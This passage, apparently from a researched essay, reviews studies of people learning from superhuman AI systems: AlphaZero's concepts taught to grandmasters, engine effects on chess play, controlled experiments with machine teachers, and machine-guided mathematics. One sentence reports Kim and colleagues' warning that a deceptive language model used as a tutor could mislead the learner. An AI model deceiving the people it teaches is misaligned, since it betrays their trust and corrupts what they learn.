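Others besides Carlsen credited AlphaZero with his new style. *El chip que inspira al genio* (García, 2020) linked AlphaZero to play that fans found more attractive. Carlsen had by then gone 115 games without losing, a streak that eventually reached 125 games, with 42 wins and 83 draws. Schut and colleagues cite *AlphaZero Ideas* (González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, 2022) as raising preliminary questions about whether other players adopt AlphaZero's ideas.

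Bilalić and colleagues looked for an effect on the quality of play by grading 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with a recent version of Stockfish. Half of the moves came from each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors, and half from their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which elite players have mostly memorized, and everything after move 60.

Among the top 20 players, accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. Both rose for decades, so the correlation alone does not show that engines caused the improvement. Juniors' accuracy jumped around 1999, when PCs, strong engines and the internet were all spreading. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found in *Training With AI* that earlier chess computers helped players by standing in for scarce human training partners. Bilalić and colleagues add that only players weaker than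 the computers benefited.

Neural engines had no measurable effect on the best players. The top 20 and the juniors played less accurately in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games or pandemic disruption. Carlsen's accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but below his peak in the early 2010s. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an abstract by Bilalić and Vaci, had attributed a substantial improvement to deep neural networks based on 2.8 million decisions, but the larger study did not confirm this.

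However, its measure of accuracy would miss some changes in style. A player loses accuracy only by choosing a move that Stockfish rates below its own choice. A player who starts choosing the sharper of two equal moves therefore gets the same grade as before, and Sadler and Regan remark that engines often rate lines as exactly equal. Sharp positions may also produce more errors later in the game. The data also end only 15 months after the release of Stockfish 12.

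Unlike elite chess moves, professional Go moves improved sharply once strong programs became available. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that Go players had more to learn. They estimate that the best Go program before AlphaGo was rated only about 2,000 Elo, compared with almost 4,000 for the best human, while chess engines before AlphaZero were already about 200 points ahead of the best players. They also point to a control group that chess lacks. Shin and colleagues had earlier found that Korean Go players who were in the army when the new programs came out, and had no access to them, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

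Ben-Moshe and Genesove measured strength differently, by how often games end in a draw. Strong players draw more often with each other than weak players do. In 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023, the share of draws rose from 23.6% before the pandemic to 27.7% after it. The rise was about four percentage points even when the same two players met again with the same colors. Ratings hardly changed, because they measure players only against each other and so don't reflect an improvement that everyone shares.

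The researchers converted each rating R after the pandemic into the earlier rating with similar results:

f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R.

A player rated 2,000 after the pandemic drew, won and lost about as often as a player rated 2,144 had before it. The gain shrinks as ratings rise and, according to the study's formula, reaches zero at about 2,690, near the level of the world's elite. The researchers fitted the formula only to games between players with average ratings from 1,700 to 2,300, so this extrapolation is weak evidence, but it agrees with the finding that the top players did not improve. The study has no data on moves or engine use, and the pandemic coincided with the release of Stockfish 12. More draws could also mean that more players had memorized safe lines.

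### Freestyle chess as a check on memory

According to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following engine-checked lines that both sides know to be equal. Bilalić and colleagues therefore removed only part of the prepared play when they left out the first ten moves.

Freestyle chess, which Bobby Fischer devised as Fischer random chess, makes memorized openings much less useful. It shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements, so a memorized Grünfeld line no longer applies. General principles still do. For example, a pawn next to a castled king can trap it whatever the opening was. If players have learned such principles from neural engines, their Freestyle play should have improved too.

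Tournament standings, like ratings, cannot show this, because the winner could be the same whether every participant had learned the same ideas or none had. Researchers would have to grade the Freestyle moves and compare them with moves from games played before 2018.

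## The experiment that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Sadler and Regan inferred AlphaZero's ideas from its games. Researchers at DeepMind and Google looked for ideas inside its neural network, starting with ones people already had. Thomas McGrath and eight co-authors, including Been Kim and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The network passes a position through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. For each concept, such as king safety or a threat of checkmate, the researchers trained a probe, a weighted sum of one layer's activations, to predict the concept's value. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish's evaluation function, added 116 of their own, and tested the probes on 30,000 new positions.

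Many probes succeeded, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. They did badly on the untrained network, and most began to work after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By about 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's implicit piece values had settled near those that beginners learn. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

The later layers were harder to interpret, and the researchers could not explain most of the patterns there. Stockfish's score for threats also matched AlphaZero's activations less well in the last part of training. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in another grandmaster-level network. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers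 did so with only 50 to 65% accuracy.

Unfamiliar activations do not necessarily contain better ideas. Lomasov and colleagues report that their network plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo but drops toward amateur level in Freestyle chess, so some of the patterns its deeper layers encode may help only from the usual starting position.

McGrath and his co-authors ended their paper by asking whether people could "learn something new" from AlphaZero. Five of the nine then tested this in a study led by Lisa Schut of the University of Oxford.

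### A concept as a direction

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. This direction, called a concept vector, is a list of weights, one for each activation. To score how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply each activation by its weight and add the products.

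Researchers need labeled positions to train a probe, and nobody can label positions for a concept that people do not have. Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's search, which chooses one line of play and rejects others, presumably for a reason. They looked for a vector that scores each position in the chosen line above the corresponding position in a rejected line.

Many vectors can do this. The researchers chose the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. This favors sparse vectors, where most weights are zero, and fits their rule that a concept contains nothing irrelevant. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 1 and 4 in the rejected line. A weight of 1 on the second activation and 0 on the others gives the lines scores of 5 and 1, separating them with a single activation.

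The researchers added rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, which rules out many vectors that fit only by chance. If AlphaZero chose a line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the comparison, so that the chosen line had to score lower. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero had rated about equal, because the choice between them could have been arbitrary. The method finds one vector for each plan, so it can miss plans that combine several concepts. It can also miss concepts that the network does not store as a direction.

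Schut and colleagues looked for advanced knowledge in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They focused on layers 19 and 23 of the network. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The researchers take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games do not. But the count measures variety, which unusual positions can increase without containing good ideas.

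### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or fitted only one position. To remove them, the researchers first tested whether they could teach each concept to another neural network. They collected prototypes, positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher, AlphaZero itself, on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to imitate the teacher's move probabilities, then counted how often the two chose the same move in the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

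The student networks learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, their play in such positions matched that of AlphaZero versions trained for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. Because the students share AlphaZero's design and early training, a concept they can learn may still be too hard for a person.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions in the activations from human games and, separately, from AlphaZero's games. They rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from each set, using the same number of directions. The novelty score is the error of the human version minus the error of the AlphaZero version, so a positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept better. They kept a concept only if its score was positive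 for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty score compares games, so it does not directly measure what players know, and grandmasters may understand an idea that they rarely play. Schut and colleagues preferred a numerical score to judging verbal descriptions, because any description in existing words makes a new concept sound like an old one.

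In one example, White's queen and rooks are in position to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

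### Four pupils and three phases

The pupils were four grandmasters in the top 0.004% of ranked players, and all had held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had analyzed AlphaZero's games for the earlier study, so at least one pupil already knew its style well.

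Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In Phase 1 they chose a move in each position and explained their thinking. In Phase 2 they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's continuations. In Phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3 at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the Phase 1 positions twice, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions.

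Schut and colleagues allowed two hours for Phase 1, one for Phase 2 and two for Phase 3, according to the preprint. A player with three concepts had about ten minutes for each test puzzle and twenty minutes to learn each concept. They also marked a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong, so a lucky guess was less likely to count.

| Grandmaster | Correct in Phase 1 | Correct in Phase 3 |
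|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

These counts come from the journal version. The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. The journal version gives it as 7 of 15 (47%) but still lists the improvement from 38% as 6 percentage points, when it should be 9.

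### How much the counts can bear

The players solved 11 more puzzles after the lesson than before it. The researchers assigned the puzzles at random, so easier puzzles could have ended up in Phase 3 only by chance. If the lesson had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about one time in forty. The size of the improvement is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 40 percentage points.

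Much of the improvement came from the player who began with no correct answers. The other three together went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. One of those three solved only one more puzzle than before.

The results by concept are similarly uncertain. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That average is a total gain of 11 puzzles, which is consistent with the counts, but the standard error seems too small. By the usual formula, 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls with that total have a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement would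 still be statistically significant with a standard error near that minimum, but by a much smaller margin.

No two players studied the same concept, so the results cannot show whether a concept was easy to learn or the player was especially good at learning. Schut and colleagues chose this design to cover more concepts, since they could not know in advance which ones people could learn. In the abstract, they describe the human study as preliminary and its result as a proof of concept.

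### One concept learned and one not

The researchers discuss two puzzles for one of the concepts in detail. In the first, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops a bishop toward the center. AlphaZero instead played 9.Bg5, where Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, giving the same position as the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

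The pawn matters because of a sacrifice four moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen recaptures there. Black's knight jumps to g4, which lets a bishop attack the queen. White takes the knight with 13.hxg4 and gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White continues to develop and has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

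In the second puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 to prepare a pawn sacrifice on b4, near its own king. The grandmaster missed the queen move and later called it useful, but described the b4 advance as "not natural". The researchers think both puzzles use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but they concede that the connection is not immediately clear. They also compared the concept vector with vectors for human concepts and found it related to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

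This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3. Before the lesson, the whole group solved an average of one in four puzzles. A player with that chance on each puzzle would solve at least two of four about 26% of the time, so the improvement on this concept alone is weak evidence that the grandmaster had learned it.

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The player found AlphaZero's move g4 before the lesson, then rejected its move 18.a4 in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as one possible cause of such results. The player may also have already known enough of the idea to find g4, or may have found the second puzzle harder. Four puzzles in each phase are too few to tell which explanation is right.

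### Learning, priming or calculation

The study had no control group. Randomly assigning the puzzles balanced their difficulty, but anything else that changed between Phases 1 and 3 could have helped the players. For example, after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they knew that the natural move was often wrong, which helps in a puzzle even without learning a particular concept.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They reply that experienced players routinely look for hidden ideas, so priming should affect them less than weaker players. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. When the researchers taught neural networks, they used the right control, comparing a concept's prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games. A larger study could apply this control to people by having half of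 the grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same test.

The scoring also counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it. Different versions of AlphaZero can choose different moves when the options are nearly equal. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compared the replies of four training runs in a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two runs gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave more than 85% to the pawn move a6. Strong players consider the two moves about equally good.

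These preferences came from the network without search, so AlphaZero's puzzle solutions are probably more reliable. The researchers also filtered the puzzles, but they acknowledge in the preprint that one was bad. They could have used an independent engine to check whether the players' alternative answers were equally good.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection, that the grandmasters may already have known the concepts but fallen short in calculation. Players often recognize an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line, and weighing several ideas against each other can be harder than finding them. Every grandmaster knows that provoking a pawn weakness can help. To see why it helps in the example above, the player has to find 13.hxg4, the ninth move in the sequence counting both sides, and judge the position without a queen.

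The objection explains the mistakes in Phase 1 better than the improvement in Phase 3. A grandmaster probably doesn't calculate much better after an hour's lesson, but the lesson may have shown which unlikely moves were worth calculating. This counts as a new concept by Schut and colleagues' definition, which includes new connections between familiar ideas, but it might not by a stricter one. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from humans partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position, since it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

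A further test could distinguish the two explanations by giving grandmasters the critical variations in Phase 1 and asking them only to judge the final positions. If they then chose AlphaZero's move, their difficulty had been calculation, but if they still preferred their own move, they had probably lacked the concept.

Even with these objections, the study tested concept learning more directly than the records of professional Go and chess can. The players had to find moves in new positions without the machine, so they could not repeat a move they had seen. But the test came soon after the lesson, and the study did not examine whether the players remembered the ideas later or used them in tournaments.

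Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because AlphaZero is not public and the original researchers withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy. The puzzles are public, and Leela Chess Zero could take AlphaZero's place in a larger study with grandmasters, but no such study appears to have been published by December 2026.

### Language models as teachers

Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters the concepts by showing them lines of moves, because generated explanations could be wrong. They suggested letting players in a later study try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would help them understand why it had rejected those moves.

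Kim and colleagues propose going further by teaching through conversation. In their hypothetical example, a language model based on AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then designs puzzles that lead step by step to a new concept, and the player can ask questions along the way. Kim and colleagues call the concept "super_chess_37" because it has no human name. The idea draws on neologism learning, which adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary to stand for a concept, such as what the model treats as a good answer. With such a word, a player and a model could discuss the concept without first translating it into existing chess terms.

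Kim and colleagues have not run such an experiment and expect it to be hard to evaluate. Each conversation depends on what the learner says, so researchers cannot easily repeat it or compare it with a control. They suggest using language models in place of some learners, while still judging the method by whether people do better at a task. They also warn that the approach depends on a cooperative model, because a deceptive one could mislead the learner.

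*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that learning from superhuman systems is already easier because models can explain their reasoning in English, but in chess, language models' explanations often rest on superficial features of the board. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models why Stockfish preferred one move to another in 100 positions from master games. Each model saw four positions that followed from the better move and four from the worse one. It had to write a motif, a short program that returned "true" for the first group and "false" for the second.

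The researchers then tested each motif on 24 new positions. Eight came from the better move, eight from the worse one, and eight from lines that began with the better move but lost the advantage later. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on the three groups, so a motif that only recognized the surrounding position would fail on the last group. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when the researchers simply asked it for motifs, and the best of the eight models averaged 17.3%. One of Fable 5's motifs checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of the examples but did not explain White's advantage.

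The models did much better with a method called BinProp. A model proposes motifs one at a time, and the method keeps those that occur more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and do not largely duplicate another motif. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that best separate the two sets of positions. Fable 5's average rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight. Many of the motifs were familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops or a dangerous passed pawn. Some were less usual, including one by Anthropic's Opus 5 that compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves.

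Fifteen titled players, none of them grandmasters, compared BinProp's explanations with the models' direct ones. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split. When all the players who saw a question agreed, they chose BinProp's explanation 74.6% of the time. Press and Golubev did not test whether reading the explanations helped anyone find good moves in new positions.

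## Controlled experiments on learning a machine's strategy rather than copying its moves

Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters but had no control group. With ordinary volunteers, researchers can recruit hundreds of people, randomly assign some to learn from a machine, and count how many people find the machine's strategy unaided. But the tasks have to be small, and the volunteers are not experts.

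### A game in which early losses pay

Brinkmann and colleagues designed a game around people's reluctance to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A player makes ten moves through a network of 12 nodes. Each link is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and the player sees only the links out of the current node. The nodes have hidden levels from 0 to 3. Getting from level 0 to level 3 costs at least three losses of 50 points, and only links at level 3 are worth 400.

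A player who avoids losses can go back and forth between two nodes and collect 200 points each time, for a maximum of 10 × 200 = 2,000. A player who takes three losses first can reach 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

The machine players were small programs that learned by trial and error from the points they scored. They trained for about five minutes on 1,000 networks. They first adopted the loss-avoiding strategy, then abandoned it for the better one. Human players practiced on six networks in five minutes.

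The researchers recruited 1,155 people online and assigned them at random to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. The other 15 populations were entirely human, and no population had machines after the first generation.

Players in later generations learned from the previous generation. Each saw the average scores of five earlier players and chose one as a teacher, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. On each of four networks, the learner watched a replay of the teacher's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. Finally, the learner solved four new networks, and the next generation learned from those solutions. Players also wrote down their strategies, but the next generation did not see these descriptions.

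### One discovery among 600 people

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the better strategy. That player was in the fourth generation, and four people in the fifth learned it.

In the mixed populations, 90% of second-generation players chose a machine as their teacher. By the fifth generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Nine of the 15 mixed populations still had the strategy in the fifth generation, compared with one of the 15 human-only populations. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 200. In each of the other six mixed populations, at least one person learned the strategy from a machine, but later players lost it.

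This measure is generous, because Brinkmann and colleagues counted a population as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. The average scores were less impressive. In the second generation, players in mixed populations averaged about 1,890 points per network, compared with 1,480 in human-only populations. By the fifth generation the averages were about 1,810 and 1,590, so the gap had shrunk by almost half. Many players in the mixed populations were still not using the strategy.

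The players' written answers are evidence of what they understood. Three people who did not know which population a player came from checked each answer for the idea of deliberately taking losses. In the later generations of the mixed populations, 2.7% of players mentioned this idea before watching a teacher and 39.8% did afterwards. The share afterwards was about 30% to 50% in each of these generations. In the human-only populations, 1.9% mentioned it after watching a teacher. One player there who avoided losses wrote that taking them "makes no sense, after all".

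### Hard to discover, easy to learn and visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a strategy discovered by a machine to change how people solve problems. People must be unlikely to find the strategy themselves (high discovery difficulty), able to learn it and pass it on (low transmission difficulty), and able to see that it works better than what they already do.

The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot experiments to meet the first two conditions at once. In the first round, nobody found the strategy on their own, but people could not repeat it after seeing it either. After the researchers added a written description, 4 of 10 people reproduced it. Most learners succeeded in a simpler game, but some untaught players then found the strategy too. A few had reasoned backward from the largest rewards, so the researchers hid the parts of the network that a player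 had not yet reached. In the last round, 9 of 20 learners reproduced the strategy without error.

The researchers therefore tuned the game until it contained a strategy of the right difficulty. The experiment tests whether people keep such a strategy once a machine has found it, but not how often machines find one.

The researchers used a computer simulation to vary how hard the strategy was to discover and to copy. Machines helped most when a simulated person had between about a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovering the strategy on an exploratory attempt, and when learners copied it fairly reliably. If the chance of discovery was higher, people found the strategy without machines. It was also essential that learners chose teachers by score, because when they picked teachers at random, the machines' discovery almost completely disappeared.

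The simulated machines differed from the simulated people only in being 1,000 times as likely to make the discovery. The real machine players also had more experience, having practiced on 1,000 networks while each person practiced on six. In Bostrom's terms, this resembles speed more than quality. Participants typically took just under 14 minutes, so the 600 people in the human-only populations made one discovery in roughly 140 hours of combined effort, which means the strategy is rare but within human reach.

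### Telling a concept from a copy

Brinkmann and colleagues' design suggests four signs that a person has learned a concept and is not just imitating, though each sign can mislead on its own.

| Sign | What it argues against | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new cases | The person memorized particular moves | The new cases may closely resemble the old ones |
| Success without the machine | The person relies on the machine's answers | A memorized routine also works without the machine |
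| Stating the idea in words | The person follows a habit without knowing why | People can repeat a rule that they cannot apply |
| Passing the idea on | Only one exceptional person could learn it | A routine can spread without anyone understanding it |

The mixed populations showed all four signs, but the rule they needed was simply to take a loss whenever one was available. The researchers chose this rule after learners in earlier pilots struggled to take an exact number of losses. A player could follow it on a new network without knowing why it worked, though the better written answers suggest that some players did know. One player wrote that early losses put the player "in a position to maximize" the moves that followed.

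Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, explain mathematically why a concept helps with new cases. In their example, a farmer can run only one trial to learn the effects of two fertilizers. Each effect has variance σ², a measure of the farmer's uncertainty, and the trial's result includes random noise with variance s². A farmer who knows that both fertilizers work mainly by supplying nitrogen expects their effects to have a correlation ρ, and can test both together. The best single trial then reduces the average uncertainty about the two effects by

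(1 + ρ)²σ⁴ / 2[(1 + ρ)σ² + s²].

A farmer who does not know about nitrogen treats the effects as unrelated (ρ = 0). If σ² and s² are both 1 and ρ is 0.9, the trial removes 62% of the uncertainty for a farmer who knows about nitrogen and 25% for one who does not. The advantage disappears with unlimited trials, because a farmer can then learn everything from data. People usually have few cases to learn from, so a concept helps them more than it helps a machine that can practice on thousands. Davies and Sankar also report an experiment in Uganda in which farmers who received concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only data.

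Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, directly compared teaching a strategy with teaching moves. Their participants guided a spider through a web in three steps. Each location hid a gain or loss, and participants could pay a small fee to reveal it before moving. Gains and losses were at most 4 in the first step, 8 in the second and 48 in the third. The researchers computed that the best strategy was to inspect the final locations first and stop looking as soon as one showed a gain of 48.

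One group practiced with a computer tutor that gave feedback on how they planned. If a participant inspected the wrong location, the tutor imposed a delay and highlighted a better choice. A second group received feedback only on their moves, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without feedback, scored so that random choice earned 0 and the best strategy earned 100. In a second experiment, the test was a harder flight-planning task with five steps.

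| Feedback during practice | Score on the same task | Test rounds begun by inspecting a final location | Score on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| On how participants planned | 94.4 | 97.7% | 74.6 |
| On the moves they chose | 73.5 | 64.5% | 57.0 |
| None | 77.0 | 66.1% | 57.5 |

Telling participants the right move helped no more than letting them practice alone. Those who had learned the planning strategy used it on a different task, and in a third experiment, participants who had learned it still scored 81.2 on that task a day later. This is strong evidence that they had acquired the strategy. But people in the other groups also started from the end in about two-thirds of test rounds, so many of them could find the strategy without the tutor.

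People can also go beyond what a machine teaches them. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), volunteers assigned tasks to workers in a virtual kitchen. An algorithm compared people's past decisions with those of a trained neural network and chose the single if-then rule that should improve people's results the most. Volunteers who saw this rule as a tip did better than those who saw no tip or a tip from a simpler method. As they gained experience, they also found improvements that the tip did not mention. Imitation alone would not produce those improvements, although practice could have contributed to them.

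### Experiments on ultra-strong machine learning

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a machine could meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion by teaching people more than they could learn from the data alone. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. They saw invented chemical substances, facts about how the substances were related, and examples of pairs that did or did not give off heat when they reacted. The hidden rule had the same logical form as "X is a grandparent of Y", with chemical relations in place of mother and father.

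Of the 22 students who first studied the examples alone, 13 tried to write the rule and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven on a test of the rule. They then saw the rule that the researchers' program, Metagol, had learned from the same examples, and their average on a second test rose to 5.24. Another 21 students saw the rule without studying the examples first and averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant, so studying the examples first probably does not explain the gain.

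Every student already knew what a grandparent is. Metagol's rule helped them recognize this familiar relation under unfamiliar names, which is useful, but it did not teach them a concept that humans lack.

Ai and colleagues used a game with the same structure as tic-tac-toe, in which players win by occupying three territories on one island or three with the same resource. They compared 29 people who studied examples with 29 who also received explanations from a machine-learned strategy. The explanations helped in positions where the player could win in two moves, by creating two threats while leaving the opponent none, but hurt where the win took three moves. Nobody described the three-move strategy well in writing.

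To explain the difference, the researchers estimated how many possible rules a learner would have to search through:

B = mⁿ p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ,

where n is the number of clauses in the strategy, m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic relations and j is the most conditions a clause can have. With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, a two-clause strategy gives 1,024 possibilities and a four-clause strategy about a million. The three-move strategy has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion. The participants' written answers suggested a limit of two clauses for the general public and four for university students. But the researchers estimated these limits from the same experiment, so the formula fits the results without having predicted them.

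Breaking a strategy into smaller lessons may help people learn it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) explored how people can reuse concepts they have already learned when they meet new ones. Some of the same researchers later reported that explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method that sorts a list by merging shorter sorted lists.

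The 2025 study *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, by Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton, tested whether language models could write the explanations. The task was to find one faulty component in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative first test. If a test divides the possible faults into two groups, and the smaller group contains a fraction q of them, the test gives on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

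bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four gives 1 bit, while one that divides them one and seven gives 0.54. The strategy is therefore to choose the most even split.

A program learned this strategy in logical form, and language models turned it into plain English. Other language models graded the explanations, and the researchers chose from the top quarter. They rejected some highly rated explanations because they ignored the structure of the circuit. Participants then practiced on circuits and took a test of 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list.

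The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations and 42 received short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three areas. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation, while the language models' explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers had not planned this subgroup comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

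The language models' explanations were longer than the experts', and the researchers suspect that the extra length overloaded learners. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, wrote the final explanations, and learners could not ask them questions. The study is therefore poor evidence about what the much stronger models of late 2026 could teach in a conversation.

### From volunteers to experts

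Each of these experiments taught a strategy that was new to many participants but already well known. Accepting a loss for a later gain is a familiar idea in chess, planning backward is standard advice, and programmers routinely search by halving. The experiments show that people can learn a strategy they failed to find themselves, but they don't show that machines have strategies a whole profession has failed to find.

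Results from volunteers don't automatically apply to experts. Experts can learn more complicated ideas, so a strategy that overwhelms volunteers may suit a grandmaster. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines' recommended lines often exceed what most players can carry out, particularly non-experts. But experts also discover more on their own, so a strategy that only one volunteer in 600 finds may be obvious to them. Ai and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they first used ordinary tic-tac-toe. Their explanations had no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well.

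Brinkmann and colleagues' game also differs from professional work in time and feedback. Its volunteers had minutes to find a strategy, while professionals have spent careers looking for better ones. The game displayed each possible teacher's average score, so learners could easily identify the best, whereas a mathematician or biologist may need months to tell whether a machine's idea is better than the usual approach.

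Researchers could use the generational design with experts by having grandmasters who had learned a concept from AlphaZero teach it to others who had never seen its games. A control group could learn from teachers who had studied only random positions. If the first group of students did better on new puzzles, the experts would have understood the concept well enough to teach it without the machine.

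## Conjectures and constructions that machine learning gave to mathematicians

Mathematicians have taken ideas from machines in their own research, where no experimenter chose what they would learn. The early cases came before language models could prove hard theorems. In some, a neural network showed that two quantities were related, and mathematicians had to work out the relation and prove it. In others, a program produced a finished construction that anyone could check but that did not always come with an idea.

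### Predicting the signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Topologists distinguish knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends without passing through itself. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, and volumes and lengths measured in it give geometric invariants. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that limits how simple a surface the knot can bound in four dimensions.

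Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that a knot's geometric invariants could predict its algebraic ones. They computed both for large collections of knots, including about 1.7 million with up to 16 crossings, and trained a small neural network to predict the signature, an algebraic invariant, from the geometric measurements. On knots outside its training data, the network was right 78% of the time, against 25% for a baseline, and was never off by more than 2. This showed that the signature and the geometric measurements were related, but the network did not provide an explicit formula for the relation.

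To find out which measurements mattered, the team used a technique called attribution. They gave each input i the score

rᵢ = average over the knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's error and xᵢ the input's value. An input scores highly if a small change in it would change the error a lot. Three numbers stood out, and all of them describe a tube-shaped region around the knot called the cusp. The tube's surface unrolls into a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot and is a real number. The other, μ, runs around it and is a complex number with a real and an imaginary part. A second network that received only these three numbers did about as well as the first.

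The mathematicians then looked for a formula. They plotted the signature against the three numbers and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ),

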